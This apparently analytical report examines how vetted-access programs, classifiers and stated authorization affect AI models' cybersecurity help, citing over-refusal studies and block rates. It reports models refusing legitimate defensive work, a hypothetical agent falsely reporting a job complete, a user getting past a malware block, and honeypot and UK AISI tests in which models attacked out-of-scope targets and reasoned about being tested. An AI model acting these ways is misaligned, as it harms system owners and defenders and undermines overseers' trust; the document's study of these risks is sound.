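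Astra's release in September showed even more clearly that a model can be capable of work its developer blocks. The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026) reported the perfect score alongside OpenAI's decision to limit the model to code review and patching. Astra's 39.0% in the November table comes from OpenAI's own version of ExploitBench, which uses recently published flaws and is probably harder, so the lower score doesn't mean that the model's skill had declined.

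### Everyday defensive work

OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue for code review, malware analysis, incident response and checking patches, but its August announcement gives no completion rate for these tasks with and without Blue. The published rate covers exploit chains, which most defenders rarely need and for which Blue is least suitable. Blue may remove most of the refusals an incident responder gets in a normal week, but someone who read only the published rate would conclude that it is nearly worthless.

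SRE-Bench is probably the closest of the November tests to everyday defense, since malware analysts often have to work out what a compiled program does without its source code. Astra met all six goals on 62.5% of the tasks under standard safeguards and on 88.0% with reduced refusals, so relaxing the safeguards removed about two thirds of the failures. GPT-6 Cyber did slightly better, at 92.8%. An ordinary user could already do much of this work under standard safeguards, and some of the failed attempts may also have produced useful partial answers.

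For the GPT-6 Cyber system card, OpenAI also measured completion rates on authorized security tasks. Park writes that differences between access settings appear more broadly on these tasks than on RemoteExploitBench. But the tasks include exploit development and red teaming, so this test too covers work well beyond what a typical defender does day to day.

Anthropic could measure the effect of safeguards separately from differences between models, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights. It could send the same set of requests to Fable 5 from an ordinary account and to Mythos 5 from accounts in each CVP tier, with fallback turned off. Any consistent difference in how many requests were completed would then come from the safeguards around the model. Anthropic's ExploitBench comparison of Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 can't replace this test, because it doesn't show how often the safeguards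 block requests at each tier.

The usefulness of such a test would depend largely on which requests it included. Routine questions about malware and patches would show what Defense Access adds for the people most likely to have it. Requests about exploits and penetration testing would show where Red Team Access becomes necessary. Anthropic would also need to include requests that it forbids in every tier, because otherwise a setting that answers everything would look best.

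## Experiments on stated authorization and operators' instructions

OpenAI controls the access levels described in the previous section. An operator has a weaker tool, the system prompt, where it can state who its users are. Suppose a security company builds a chat assistant on a general-purpose model and writes in the system prompt that every user is a licensed penetration tester. The prompt would read the same whether the company had checked every license or had added the sentence because the assistant kept refusing.

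### What an operator can permit

OpenAI gives each instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the levels in descending order as root, system, developer, user and guideline. Only OpenAI sets root and system rules. Root rules apply in every conversation, while system rules can vary by product or by a characteristic of the user, such as age. "Developer" is OpenAI's word for the operator, whose instructions outrank the user's but not OpenAI's hard rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* illustrates the difference between defaults and hard rules. The model should generally roast a user who asks for it, because the rule against abuse is only a default, but it should not help a user make a bomb, even if an operator allows it.

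OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, puts the main rules that affect hacking at root level. Models must not facilitate illicit behavior or give detailed, actionable steps for activities that are illicit or could harm people or property. The security company can't switch these rules off, but it can supply a fact they depend on, such as the server owner's consent, which makes a break-in a normal service instead of a crime. The Model Spec also bars agents from hacking unless "explicitly authorized by applicable instructions", which can include an operator's instructions.

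Context changes the right answer in other areas too. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should list common shoplifting methods for a shopkeeper who asks about them, but not for someone who asks how to get away with shoplifting. OpenAI acknowledges that a thief could pose as a shopkeeper, and treats this as misuse to be handled under its usage policies.

The statement about licenses probably helps least with requests for working attack code. The Model Spec calls for giving information with both harmful and legitimate uses as neutral facts, without step-by-step instructions that could amplify the harm, and it makes no exception for research. A licensed tester could therefore get a good explanation of an attack but not the exploit. OpenAI's models write exploits for vetted users, so the company must also apply more detailed rules than those in the Model Spec.

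These rules come from the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, which OpenAI revised on October 29, 2026. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, the revision reorganized the guidance around five values and adjusted some defaults. The release note mentions no change to the order of authority, but the rules on security work may have changed.

However willing the operator's statement makes the model, a separate classifier may still block the request.

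### Refusals in a student competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined how models respond when real defenders claim authorization. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 had measured false refusals in 2024, but with synthetic prompts. The new study used 2,390 single-message requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so all the requests were legitimate. The researchers tested three models from 2024 and counted 12.2% of the answers as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

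Students who mentioned their authorization, for example by writing that they were on the blue team (the defending side), got more refusals than those who didn't.

| Feature of the request | Refusal rate with it | Refusal rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed authorization | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claimed authorization, among requests with an offensive term | 50.0% | 28.7% |
| Claimed authorization, compared with rewritten versions of the same requests | 21.8% | 13.7% |
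| An offensive term such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% | 11.2% |

The 50% figure is weak evidence because it rests on roughly five refusals. The percentages imply that about 118 requests contained an offensive term and that only about ten of those also claimed authorization. The comparison in the first row is firmer, since between 100 and 150 requests claimed authorization. But people are more likely to explain themselves when they know that a request sounds bad. The models may have refused these requests because of what the students wanted, and would perhaps have refused more of them without the explanation.

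The researchers also identified claims of authorization by searching for keywords, including "our network", "competition" and "defender". "Defender" is also part of the name of Microsoft's antivirus program, so a question about configuring Windows Defender could count as a claim of authorization.

Rewriting the requests is a better test because the task stays the same. In one case, a student preparing for a competition try-out asked Llama for a "sprayer", a program that tries default passwords on every web application in a network, and Llama refused. The researchers had a language model rewrite the request to say the tool was for a "cybersecurity challenge", and Llama then gave an outline. But the new version still mentioned a harmless purpose, so this case doesn't show what happens when a user gives none.

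The test also has a selection problem. The researchers describe rewriting requests that the models had refused, so the refusal rate could only stay the same or fall. Models often answer differently on a second attempt, and some would probably have complied if the researchers had resent the original text, but the study reports no such control. The drop from 21.8% to 13.7% also amounts to only about ten refusals.

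The method of counting refusals adds another bias. The researchers searched the answers for phrases typical of refusals, including "potentially malicious", so a helpful answer that called a suspicious file potentially malicious would count as a refusal. This may have inflated the 34.3% refusal rate for malware analysis, one of the highest in the study. When three of the researchers read a sample of 200 answers, they judged 35% to be refusals, while the automatic method counted 50%.

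The study is therefore reasonable evidence that claiming authorization did not reliably prevent refusals by 2024 models, but weak evidence that it caused them. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may signal that a request is sensitive, or that models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, since attackers often make them.

The researchers also tried to predict which requests the models would refuse. A predictor that used the meaning of the whole request ranked a refused request above an answered one about 83% of the time. A predictor that used only the presence of offensive terms or claims of authorization did so 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that the models responded more to a request's general resemblance to harmful content than to particular words. Some of the gap arises simply because a phrase that appears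 in one request in twenty can't explain refusals of the other nineteen. Still, an operator probably can't fix most refusals just by avoiding a few words.

The students typed their claims as ordinary users, so the study didn't test claims in an operator's system prompt. Campbell and colleagues worry that the same effect could disrupt security agents, whose system prompts are likely to include claims of authorization. A person can rephrase a refused question, but an agent might skip the step and report the job as complete. The risk is plausible, but the study didn't test agents, and newer models may respond differently.

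A second paper shows that a few words of context can also change the answers of newer models. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, gave three frontier models two requests for identical actions. Both requests were to use a set of credentials to search a company's cloud storage for files with names containing words like "password", download those files and erase the recent activity logs. All three models refused one version and complied with the other because the preambles differed. One preamble apparently stated a malicious purpose. The paper gives a single example and no refusal rates, so it shows that stated intent can matter but not how often it does.

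### A claim that anyone can type

The example also shows the danger of relying on what users say about themselves. The models complied with requests to steal credentials and erase logs unless the request included the wrong preamble, which an attacker can easily leave out. Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the security firm Irregular, argue that refusals should depend on a request's technical content instead. They cite GTG-1002, the hacking operation behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, to show how hard it is to deal with attackers who hide their intent and split their work into small requests.

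By Bayes' rule, a claim of authorization multiplies the odds that a user is an attacker by P(claim | attacker) / P(claim | defender). In the student competition, only about one request in twenty contained such a claim, even though every user was a defender. If attackers made the claim in a fifth of their requests, it would multiply the odds by four (0.20 / 0.05), and a model that treated it as evidence of an attack would be correct. Professionals may mention their authorization more often than students do, but attackers can copy whatever professionals write.

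Defenders of stated authorization can reply that it shifts responsibility to the user, because someone who lies to get an exploit has knowingly broken the rules and left a record of it. OpenAI reasons similarly that it would rather answer a shopkeeper who asks about shoplifting and act against accounts that misuse the answer. But the threat of losing an account deters an anonymous attacker, who can open another, much less than a registered company with a contract and a reputation to protect.

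A statement by a verified operator is therefore more informative, provided the operator knows its users. If the security company checks each license against a public register, the statement in its system prompt is based on a real check. But an attacker can simply sign up if the company accepts anyone with an email address, and the developer's check of the company then achieves very little.

Linder and colleagues also accept that identity checks can justify wider access. They propose rating each request on five properties, regardless of the user's stated intent: how much of an attack the model would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the task takes, how much it helps defense, and how often legitimate users ask for it. A developer could then allow riskier requests from users who have passed stricter checks.

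The ratings can separate requests that look almost the same. The authors' experts rated instructions for making a script run whenever someone logs in to Windows as low-risk and quite common among legitimate users. They rated instructions for doing much the same on a Cisco Meraki network device as medium-risk and uncommon, partly because attackers are harder to detect there. A model could apply this distinction without knowing anything about the user. The authors acknowledge that it would still miss an attack that someone had divided into harmless-looking pieces.

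### Attaching access to accounts and requests

Vetted programs replace the user's typed claim of authorization with a record that the user can't edit. The developer checks an organization or person in advance, and then only needs to identify the account behind each request.

Approved OpenAI customers choose their access by naming a model, so they can send security work to a Daybreak model and everything else to an ordinary one. OpenAI's *Changelog* presents the Daybreak models as tools for explicitly authorized engagements, but approval shows only who is asking. The user's statement about the target is still useful after vetting because OpenAI can't tell from the account whether a server's owner has agreed to a particular test.

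For API customers, Anthropic ties CVP access to a workspace, which can't be the default one. It tells companies to use the approved workspace only for internal security work and to keep customer traffic in a workspace without that access. Team plans can't be split this way because approval covers every user. A company on a Team plan must not serve customers from its approved organization until Anthropic has approved the product or service.

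Whoever holds a workspace's credentials can use its access, so an API key (the secret string a program sends with each request) is worth stealing. On Claude Console, Defense Access currently allows only API keys that expire within seven days. From December 15, it won't allow API keys at all.

Customers of some third-party platforms built on Claude can also get their own approval. They ask the platform for an enrollment link, connect their account to Anthropic's verification portal and apply for Defense or Red Team Access. Anthropic can then check each customer itself instead of relying on the platform's description of its users.

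### Products that customers can't direct

A developer can also avoid relying on the user's identity by limiting what the user can ask for and receive. When Anthropic made Mythos 5 available through other products in August, it argued that direct access is riskiest because a malicious user can try to steer the model. The risk is much lower if the user can only receive a specific output, such as a patch or a security alert.

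Claude Security customers can run scans with Mythos 5, but the scans don't give them access to the model anywhere else. Each finding comes with a type, a severity rating, the model's confidence and a suggested fix. To work on a fix interactively, customers have to use whichever models their organization already has in Claude Code. Anthropic is also helping security companies build Mythos 5 into their own tools. For example, a tool for repairing flaws might use the model to write patches but give its users no way to request an exploit.

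These limits reduce misuse without preventing it. A list of severe flaws is useful to an attacker even without exploits. Anthropic describes Claude Security as a tool for scanning code the customer owns, but its announcement doesn't explain how it checks ownership, and anyone can copy an open-source project into a repository. An attacker could also hide instructions to the model in the code. Anthropic says it and its partners have measures to check that the model stays within its task.

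The CVP's rules for serving customers also depend on who directs the model:

| Offering | Who directs the model | What the customer receives | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | The approved company's staff | Finished work that the staff have reviewed | Open to applications |
| Constrained product | The company's software, for defensive work | The product's results, without the model's raw output | Open for Defense Access, with data retention |
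| Unconstrained product | The customer, for example by writing prompts | Potentially the model's own answers | Not yet available |

Anthropic approves each service or product separately and aims to decide in about a week. The applicant has to name a security contact and a company officer who signs off.

The security company's chat assistant would be an unconstrained product because its users write their own prompts, so Anthropic wouldn't currently approve it for CVP access, even if every user really were a licensed tester. The company could instead have its own staff run the tests as a managed service. The licensed testers' employers could also get their own access by applying directly, as Anthropic asks outside testing firms to do.

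Constrained products are most useful to organizations with few security staff. A small software company can have Mythos 5 search its code for flaws without employing anyone who knows how to prompt it. A hospital could get better alerts from a monitoring product it already uses. Neither has to show the model that its purpose is legitimate, because the product already defines the task.

Work that depends on open-ended questions is harder to fit into such a product. An analyst who gets an alert may want to ask what the intruder did next, but can do so only if the product's designers anticipated the question. The administrator from the first section would get little help from Claude Security, because the web server runs somebody else's software and the administrator needs to know whether that particular installation is vulnerable. A testing firm with Red Team Access and approval for a managed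 service could write the exploit, run it with the administrator's permission and report the result. The administrator would get the answer without access to the model, but would have to pay the firm and wait for its staff.

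## Block rates and users' reports from deployed systems

Published block rates for Claude Fable 5 range from under 5% to nearly 100%, because each tester counted a different set of requests. A security team's block rate is probably well above the lowest of these, since much of its work resembles what the classifiers are designed to detect.

### Block rates for Fable 5

At the June 2026 launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions. This early figure combined flags for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model. The Hacker News noted that the figure also includes correct blocks, so it gives an upper limit on total disruption but doesn't measure how often the classifiers are wrong.

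Two independent testing firms got higher rates, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Artificial Analysis ran ten tests of economically useful work and saw fallback on roughly 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic's run of FrontierBench, 74 hard technical tasks done through a command line, produced a rate between those two.

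| Tester | What it counted | Share flagged or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at launch | Sessions of all users | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in a general index | About 8% |
| Anthropic, on FrontierBench | Attempts at technical tasks | 26% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

The launch figure tells a security team almost nothing about its own work. Let s be the share of all sessions that concern security, and r the share of those sessions with a fallback. Security fallbacks are only some of the total, so s × r must be below 0.05, which gives:

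r < 0.05 / s

If security sessions made up 10% of all sessions, up to half of them could involve a fallback, and if they made up 5% or less, nearly all of them could. Counting by session also doesn't show how bad each interruption was, because a session with one rerouted question counts the same as one in which Opus 4.8 answered most of the questions.

In the FrontierBench run, the flags were concentrated in a minority of trials. Anthropic reported in the Opus 5 system card that the classifiers flagged 42% of Fable 5's calls to the model, on 26% of the trials, or about 96 of 370 (five attempts at each of 74 tasks). The other 74% of trials had no flags. If each call had an independent 42% chance of being flagged, a trial with 20 calls would avoid a flag only about once in 50,000 attempts. The flagged trials also averaged at least 1.6 times as many calls as the average trial, since they made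 up 26% of the trials but contained at least 42% of the calls. Longer trials may give a classifier more chances to fire, or one flagged passage may stay in the conversation and trigger it again.

A team can therefore expect some projects to run uninterrupted and others to be interrupted repeatedly. The benchmark can't show which security projects would be interrupted, because it mostly covers science and engineering, including computational biology and physics simulation. Anthropic didn't separate the flags by subject, and at the time it was blocking almost all biology on Fable 5.

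The flags probably lowered Fable 5's score as well. It completed 33.7% of the work, while Opus 4.8, which answered the flagged calls, completed 18.7% when run alone. If the flagged trials succeeded only at Opus 4.8's rate, the others would have succeeded about 39% of the time. The estimate is crude because the flagged tasks may have been harder, but it suggests that fallback can noticeably reduce the quality of work even for a customer who never sees a refusal.

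The classifiers probably cause most interruptions of harmless work on these models. When Anthropic tested the models without the classifiers on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of the prompts and Opus 5 refused 0.09%. The prompts covered 16 policy areas, however, so the models' own refusal rates on security work could be higher.

### Fewer interruptions on Opus 5

Anthropic's testing before Opus 5's July release led it to expect the model's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. The figure does not measure how often they intervened for customers after release.

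The FrontierBench results fit the forecast. Opus 5's classifiers flagged 5% of calls on 4% of trials, or about 15 of 370. That is 88% fewer calls and 85% fewer trials than on Fable 5, which had 42% of its calls flagged. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol's classifiers never fired on the same benchmark. All three models attempted the same tasks, so the rates depend heavily on what each developer chose to block. Opus 5's looser biology safeguards, which are similar to those on Opus 4.8, may also explain some of its lower rate.

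Another of Anthropic's tests is closer to what a security team needs. The company sampled real security traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to pick out purely defensive sessions, such as incident response, patching known flaws and defensive configuration. Opus 5 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5 did, and Anthropic expected users to find it similar to earlier Opus models. The sample may still understate how often defensive work is blocked, because people whom the earlier models had blocked might have stopped asking.

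Opus 5's classifiers also caught nearly as large a share of harmful requests as Fable 5's. If that share barely changed while interventions really fell by 85%, most of what Fable 5's classifiers stopped was work that Anthropic was willing to allow on Opus 5. Anthropic has a reason to accept the risk of allowing it, because Opus 5 is much worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws, though nearly as good at finding them.

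Users can have very different experiences even when interruptions fall by 85% on average. Suppose Fable 5 interrupted a software company's code reviewers 20 times a week, and a penetration tester just as often. Opus 5 permits searches for flaws in source code, so the reviewers' interruptions might fall to almost none. It still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation, so the tester might see no improvement.

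Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, a figure easily confused with the earlier 85%. The update mainly helped people with questions about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork. If biology had caused half of all fallbacks, the update would have reduced an overall rate of 5% to about 2.9% without changing anything for security teams.

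### Complaints from users without approval

Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, tried Fable 5 when it launched. The system automatically sent his routine incident response, detection and basic forensic tasks to Opus 4.8, according to CSO Online's *Anthropic releases Mythos-class Fable 5 model with safeguards for cyber risks* (2026). The article suggested that the classifiers might be detecting security as a topic without trying to separate harmless from malicious work.

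Vals AI's near-total refusal rate is consistent with Lee's account, but that account is one person's initial testing, and the article doesn't give the number of tasks or rerouted requests. People who are blocked are also more likely to contact a journalist than people who aren't.

How much the rerouting hindered him depends on the task. Opus 4.8 may summarize a log well. In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, which asks a model to find and exploit flaws in open-source software, Opus 4.8 made some progress on 38.5% of the targets and Mythos 5 on 80%. A defender whose search for flaws goes to the older model could therefore miss many that Fable 5 would have found.

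Later changes probably helped people with work like Lee's, but mainly if they switched models. From its launch, Opus 5 was less likely to block incident response. On Fable 5, the July changes gave flagged biology requests a better fallback, Opus 5, but left flagged security requests with Opus 4.8. Mowshowitz guessed that Anthropic had better classifiers but couldn't move them to Fable because of problems with the White House. In October, Anthropic listed incident response among the tasks for Defense Access, so it apparently still expected some of this work to need approval. Lee would have to rerun his original tasks to show whether the updates solved his problem.

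Users had made similar complaints about Claude Opus 4.7 in April. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) described asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to look for interesting patterns in new configuration options for Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. Claude Code blocked the request as a violation of the usage policy, linked to the CVP application and suggested an older model if the refusals continued.

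Organizations can apply for the CVP after they meet such a block, but in an emergency approval may come too late. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, and Red Team reviews are currently running late. An intruder can do a great deal of damage in two days, so an incident response team needs approval in advance. Mowshowitz was surprised that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had apparently responded to a break-in using only the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

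### What changed after approval

AppSec Santa, a one-person security research publication, described a small before-and-after test from the spring. Its author was investigating a *worm*, a program that spreads by itself, hidden in a hijacked release of the password manager Bitwarden's command-line tool. The worm checked whether the victim was logged in to coding assistants, including Claude Code. When the author asked Claude Code how the malicious installation script stole login tokens and where it sent them, a classifier blocked the question.

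The author applied to the CVP at noon and got approval at 3:27 p.m. The model then answered the same question, explaining which secrets the worm collected, how it prepared them for theft and how it received commands. The two attempts were only a few hours apart, so the approval very likely explains the different result. For this question, the main obstacle was evidently the classifier rather than a refusal by the model itself.

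This is direct evidence that approval can unlock defensive work. But it covers one question, and the author reconstructed the published wording from memory. Several security companies had already published analyses of the worm, so an analyst could have found much of the answer elsewhere. Approval mainly saved time in this case, and would matter more for new malware that nobody had yet explained.

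The CVP approved Helton for dual-use work after a few days, but warned that some malicious work would remain off limits. Helton, whose harmless work the safeguards had blocked days earlier, then got Claude Code to help with a kind of malware that the program still banned, and published a screenshot. Helton doesn't say in the post whether the code worked, or whether the classifiers would have allowed the same request before approval. The post therefore shows that the remaining block failed at least once on Opus 4.7, but not that approval caused the failure.

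Approved users also report blocks on permitted work, and Anthropic acknowledges that these happen. Its help pages list several possible causes:

- An administrator hasn't assigned the program to the user.
- The user is in the wrong workspace or organization.
- The work falls outside the approved tier, or the program forbids it.
- The classifier or the model has made a mistake.

In the first two cases, the user is still working under ordinary safeguards. On Claude Enterprise, for example, users with built-in roles don't get access, because an administrator must create a custom role. A workspace on Claude Console stays inactive until it meets the program's security requirements. Customers who use Claude through a cloud provider wait about five business days after approval for the Mythos models. A complaint from an approved customer is therefore hard to interpret unless the customer has checked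 the settings.

The third cause reflects a rule, so the customer needs a higher tier or a different tool. Only the last is an error in the safeguards. In its mid-2026 help article, Anthropic directed users to a report and appeal form once they had ruled out the other causes, so the company may have a rough idea of how common each cause is, but its help articles give no rates.

OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only to vetted users, but security researchers among them still complained of persistent refusals. OpenAI itself reported these complaints while introducing the model's successor, when it had a reason to emphasize the old model's faults. The complaints are still believable, because GPT-5.5-Cyber declined more than 40% of the requests in OpenAI's own completion-rate test. These refusals probably came mostly from the model's training, unlike the block that AppSec Santa's author encountered.

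### Announcements, testimonials and discoveries

Many public statements about vetted programs are announcements from companies that have just joined. Cycode, which sells software security tools, announced that membership gave it Claude's "full dual-use capabilities". Such an announcement shows that Anthropic accepted the company, and perhaps what the company hopes to do, but it can't show how many previously blocked tasks now work, because the company usually writes it before it has had much time to find out.

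NopSec, another security company, announced that its platform could use Claude through Amazon Bedrock without unnecessary interruptions. But Anthropic said in a mid-2026 help article that the CVP wasn't available on Bedrock and that approved users might still have legitimate work blocked. NopSec may have had a special arrangement, or it may have been describing a service it expected to get, but in either case its announcement isn't a test result.

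These announcements are also advertising. AppSec Santa's list of early members includes IRONSCALES, which on May 12 called itself the first email security vendor in the program, and MIND, which on May 20 called itself the first data security company. Both claims may be true, but neither is evidence of whether the companies' analysts now work faster.

Jared Atkinson's testimonial for GPT-5.6-Cyber, on behalf of SpecterOps, is more informative because it compares actual work, with under a day using the new model against weeks of intermittent effort using earlier ones. Readers still can't calculate a speedup, because "intermittent" effort over three weeks might mean three full days or thirty minutes, and Atkinson doesn't name the earlier models. His team may also have ruled out several wrong approaches before the new model started. OpenAI gave early access to a group of trusted partners and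 chose what to publish on its launch page, so partners that saw no benefit are unlikely to appear there. The testimonial is good evidence that at least one specialist team found the model valuable, but it doesn't show how much of that value came from fewer refusals.

Counts of discovered flaws have a similar weakness. OpenAI reported that its researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find at least five flaws in a popular mobile operating system and three critical ones in a popular database, one of which could let a remote attacker run code. The researchers had a permissive model with extra security training, and OpenAI could give them far more computing power than most customers can afford. Any of these three advantages could explain the results.

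The Hacker News reported that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 using Claude Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The looser safeguards that came with vetted access can't explain the increase, because Opus 4.6 had no classifiers that blocked security work. A more skilled model, a larger search or both probably explain most of it. Vetted access still mattered because it was the only way for Mozilla to get the better model.

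### A log of blocked tasks

A security team could separate these causes by keeping a log of its own work. It would choose, say, 100 real tasks before knowing which ones the safeguards will block, because if it chose only blocked tasks, chance alone would make the second attempt look better. The team would run every task several times under each set of conditions and save any notices, which show whether a classifier or the model stopped the work. Someone who didn't know which run produced each answer would check whether it was correct.

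The results might look like this invented example.

| Account | Model | Computing budget | Refused or rerouted | Attempted but wrong | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | General | Standard | 60 | 15 | 25 |
| Vetted | General | Standard | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Vetted | Cyber variant | Standard | 5 | 30 | 65 |
| Vetted | Cyber variant | Four times larger | 5 | 15 | 80 |

Approval alone adds 25 useful answers here. Switching to the cyber variant adds 15 more, roughly nine from fewer refusals and six from greater skill. The general model was right on 50 of the 80 tasks it attempted (62.5%), and at that rate it would have given about 59 useful answers on the 95 tasks the variant attempted. This split is approximate because the newly permitted tasks may be harder than the rest. The larger budget adds the last 15.

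Approval alone, without a new model or a larger budget, accounts for less than half of the gain in useful answers between the first and last rows. A company that compared only those two rows could still truthfully report that its useful answers more than tripled after it joined the program.

The team should run the ordinary and vetted accounts on the same day, because developers keep adjusting their classifiers. A task that failed in June and worked in October might have worked in October even without approval. On Claude Console, an organization can do this by assigning the CVP to one workspace and leaving another under ordinary safeguards. A Team plan can't be split this way, so the team would need to finish its run under ordinary safeguards before applying.

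AppSec Santa's test corresponds to the first two rows, but for only one question. A larger log would be harder to publish because the tasks might expose a client's systems or unfixed flaws. The team could instead keep the prompts private and publish totals for each kind of work, such as malware analysis, patch testing and exploit development. Incident responders and penetration testers could then each see how approval is likely to help with their own work.

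## Tests of the risks added by relaxed safeguards

Relaxing safeguards adds two risks. One is *misuse*, in which someone lies to get an approved account, or steals one, and uses it for an attack. The other is a *scope violation*, in which a user asks for authorized work but the model also attacks a system the user has no permission to test. OpenAI acknowledged both when it expanded Daybreak in August, writing that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks "whether from misuse or misalignment".

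A misuse classifier that blocks exploit development also helps keep the model from exploiting the wrong server, even though it doesn't check which servers are in scope. Once the developer relaxes the classifier for a penetration tester, only the model's own restraint and the isolation of its workspace keep the test within scope.

### What a thief gains

OpenAI's August completion rates also give a rough measure of misuse risk, because a model completes the same dual-use requests for someone who steals an account as for its owner. On the company's advanced requests, a thief would have gained almost nothing from a stolen Daybreak Blue account, but could have had nearly all of them completed with a Red account. Similarly, if relaxing the monitor around GPT-6 Astra lets a defender write exploits, it also lets a thief using the defender's account write them.

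A developer can still block work that hardly any defender needs and make accounts harder to steal, but neither measure fully removes the risk. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes stolen accounts and work outside the approved scope as risks among trusted users. OpenAI also warns that a user can combine steps that are each allowed, across sessions and accounts, into a harmful operation. The outcomes it worries about most are a self-spreading exploit for widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of the financial system with multibillion-dollar consequences.

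### OpenAI's scope test

OpenAI measures scope violations with a test called ExploitGym Honeypot. The model gets one of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark, and has to retrieve a hidden string of text as proof of success. OpenAI surrounds the problem with supporting services that are much easier to break into, and some of them contain a copy of the string. In the September version, nobody tells the model to leave these services alone. It is supposed to infer that they are off limits, even if its legitimate attempts keep failing.

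The table combines results from the Astra system card in September with those that Riley reported at the GPT-6 Cyber launch in November.

| Model | Version of the test | Runs with a scope violation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September | 55.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | November | 5.51% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | November | 0.07% |
| GPT-6 Cyber, with deployment safety instructions | November | 0% |

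GPT-6 Cyber stayed in scope in 99.93% of runs, compared with 94.49% for its predecessor. Astra never attacked the bait, even though it solved only 1.3% of the assigned problems.

In these tests, the model that refused less also went out of scope less often. GPT-5.6 Sol declined 98% of OpenAI's advanced requests even without classifiers, yet it attacked the bait in more than half of its runs. GPT-5.6-Cyber declined only 5% of those requests and attacked the bait in about one run in eighteen. OpenAI may have changed the tasks or the grading between September and November, so the size of the gap means little. Still, refusing a request at the start of a conversation and staying in scope during a long job are evidently different behaviors, and a developer has to train and test them separately.

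The GPT-6 Cyber result is less independent of the model's training than Astra's. OpenAI says that for Astra it built no training environments to imitate the honeypot or the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* (Johnson, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. This is a sensible way to prevent a repeat, but it makes the 0.07% figure a weaker guide to how the model would behave in unfamiliar situations.

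The models may also detect that they are being tested. OpenAI found that Sol and Astra reasoned about the test itself more often here than in simulated everyday work. Astra mostly considered whether the task was intentionally impossible, while Sol also reasoned about how the bait had been set up.

Even a very low rate matters to a team that runs many agents. At 0.07% per run, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 independent runs is:

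1 − 0.9993^1,000 ≈ 50%

At a rate of 5.51%, the team should expect about 55 violations in 1,000 runs. Ordinary work should produce fewer, since OpenAI chose extremely hard problems and planted an opportunity for violations. A model with no observed violations may still have a nonzero violation rate. If its true rate is r, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − r)^n, which stays above 5% until r reaches about 3/n. Seeing no violations in 1,500 runs is therefore compatible with a true rate of 0.2%. OpenAI cautions that Astra's result of zero violations comes from two planted services in unusual challenges and doesn't establish that the model would respect every boundary.

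### A different result from the UK

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got a much less reassuring result when it tested Astra in another situation. It simulated difficult security challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been switched on by accident. Other language models wrote the responses to Astra's actions, so Astra could not reach any real system.

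When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked simulated targets outside the permitted scope, including open-source projects, in 60 of 499 samples (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). In a subset of samples likely to produce violations, Astra considered the scope in its reasoning every time, so ignorance of the limits doesn't explain the violations. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

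Astra also frequently considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies. If it attacks only when it has worked out that nobody can be hurt, the 12% figure is weak evidence of how it would behave on real jobs. UK AISI is running further experiments on this. It notes that in real incidents, other companies' models had wrongly called parts of their environment simulated before going out of scope.

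Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticized OpenAI for leaving these findings out of Astra's launch announcement, which reported a 0% rate of exceeding the authorized target. Socket has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells protection against this kind of attack. The criticism is still fair, although OpenAI did publish the results in the system card.

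Vetted teams can make use of the drop from 12% to 0.4% by writing down which systems and networks the model must not touch, as OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to do. A claim of authorization is suspect because attackers can copy it, but they have no reason to fake a restriction, so a model can take a stated limit at face value.

### What the 2026 incidents show

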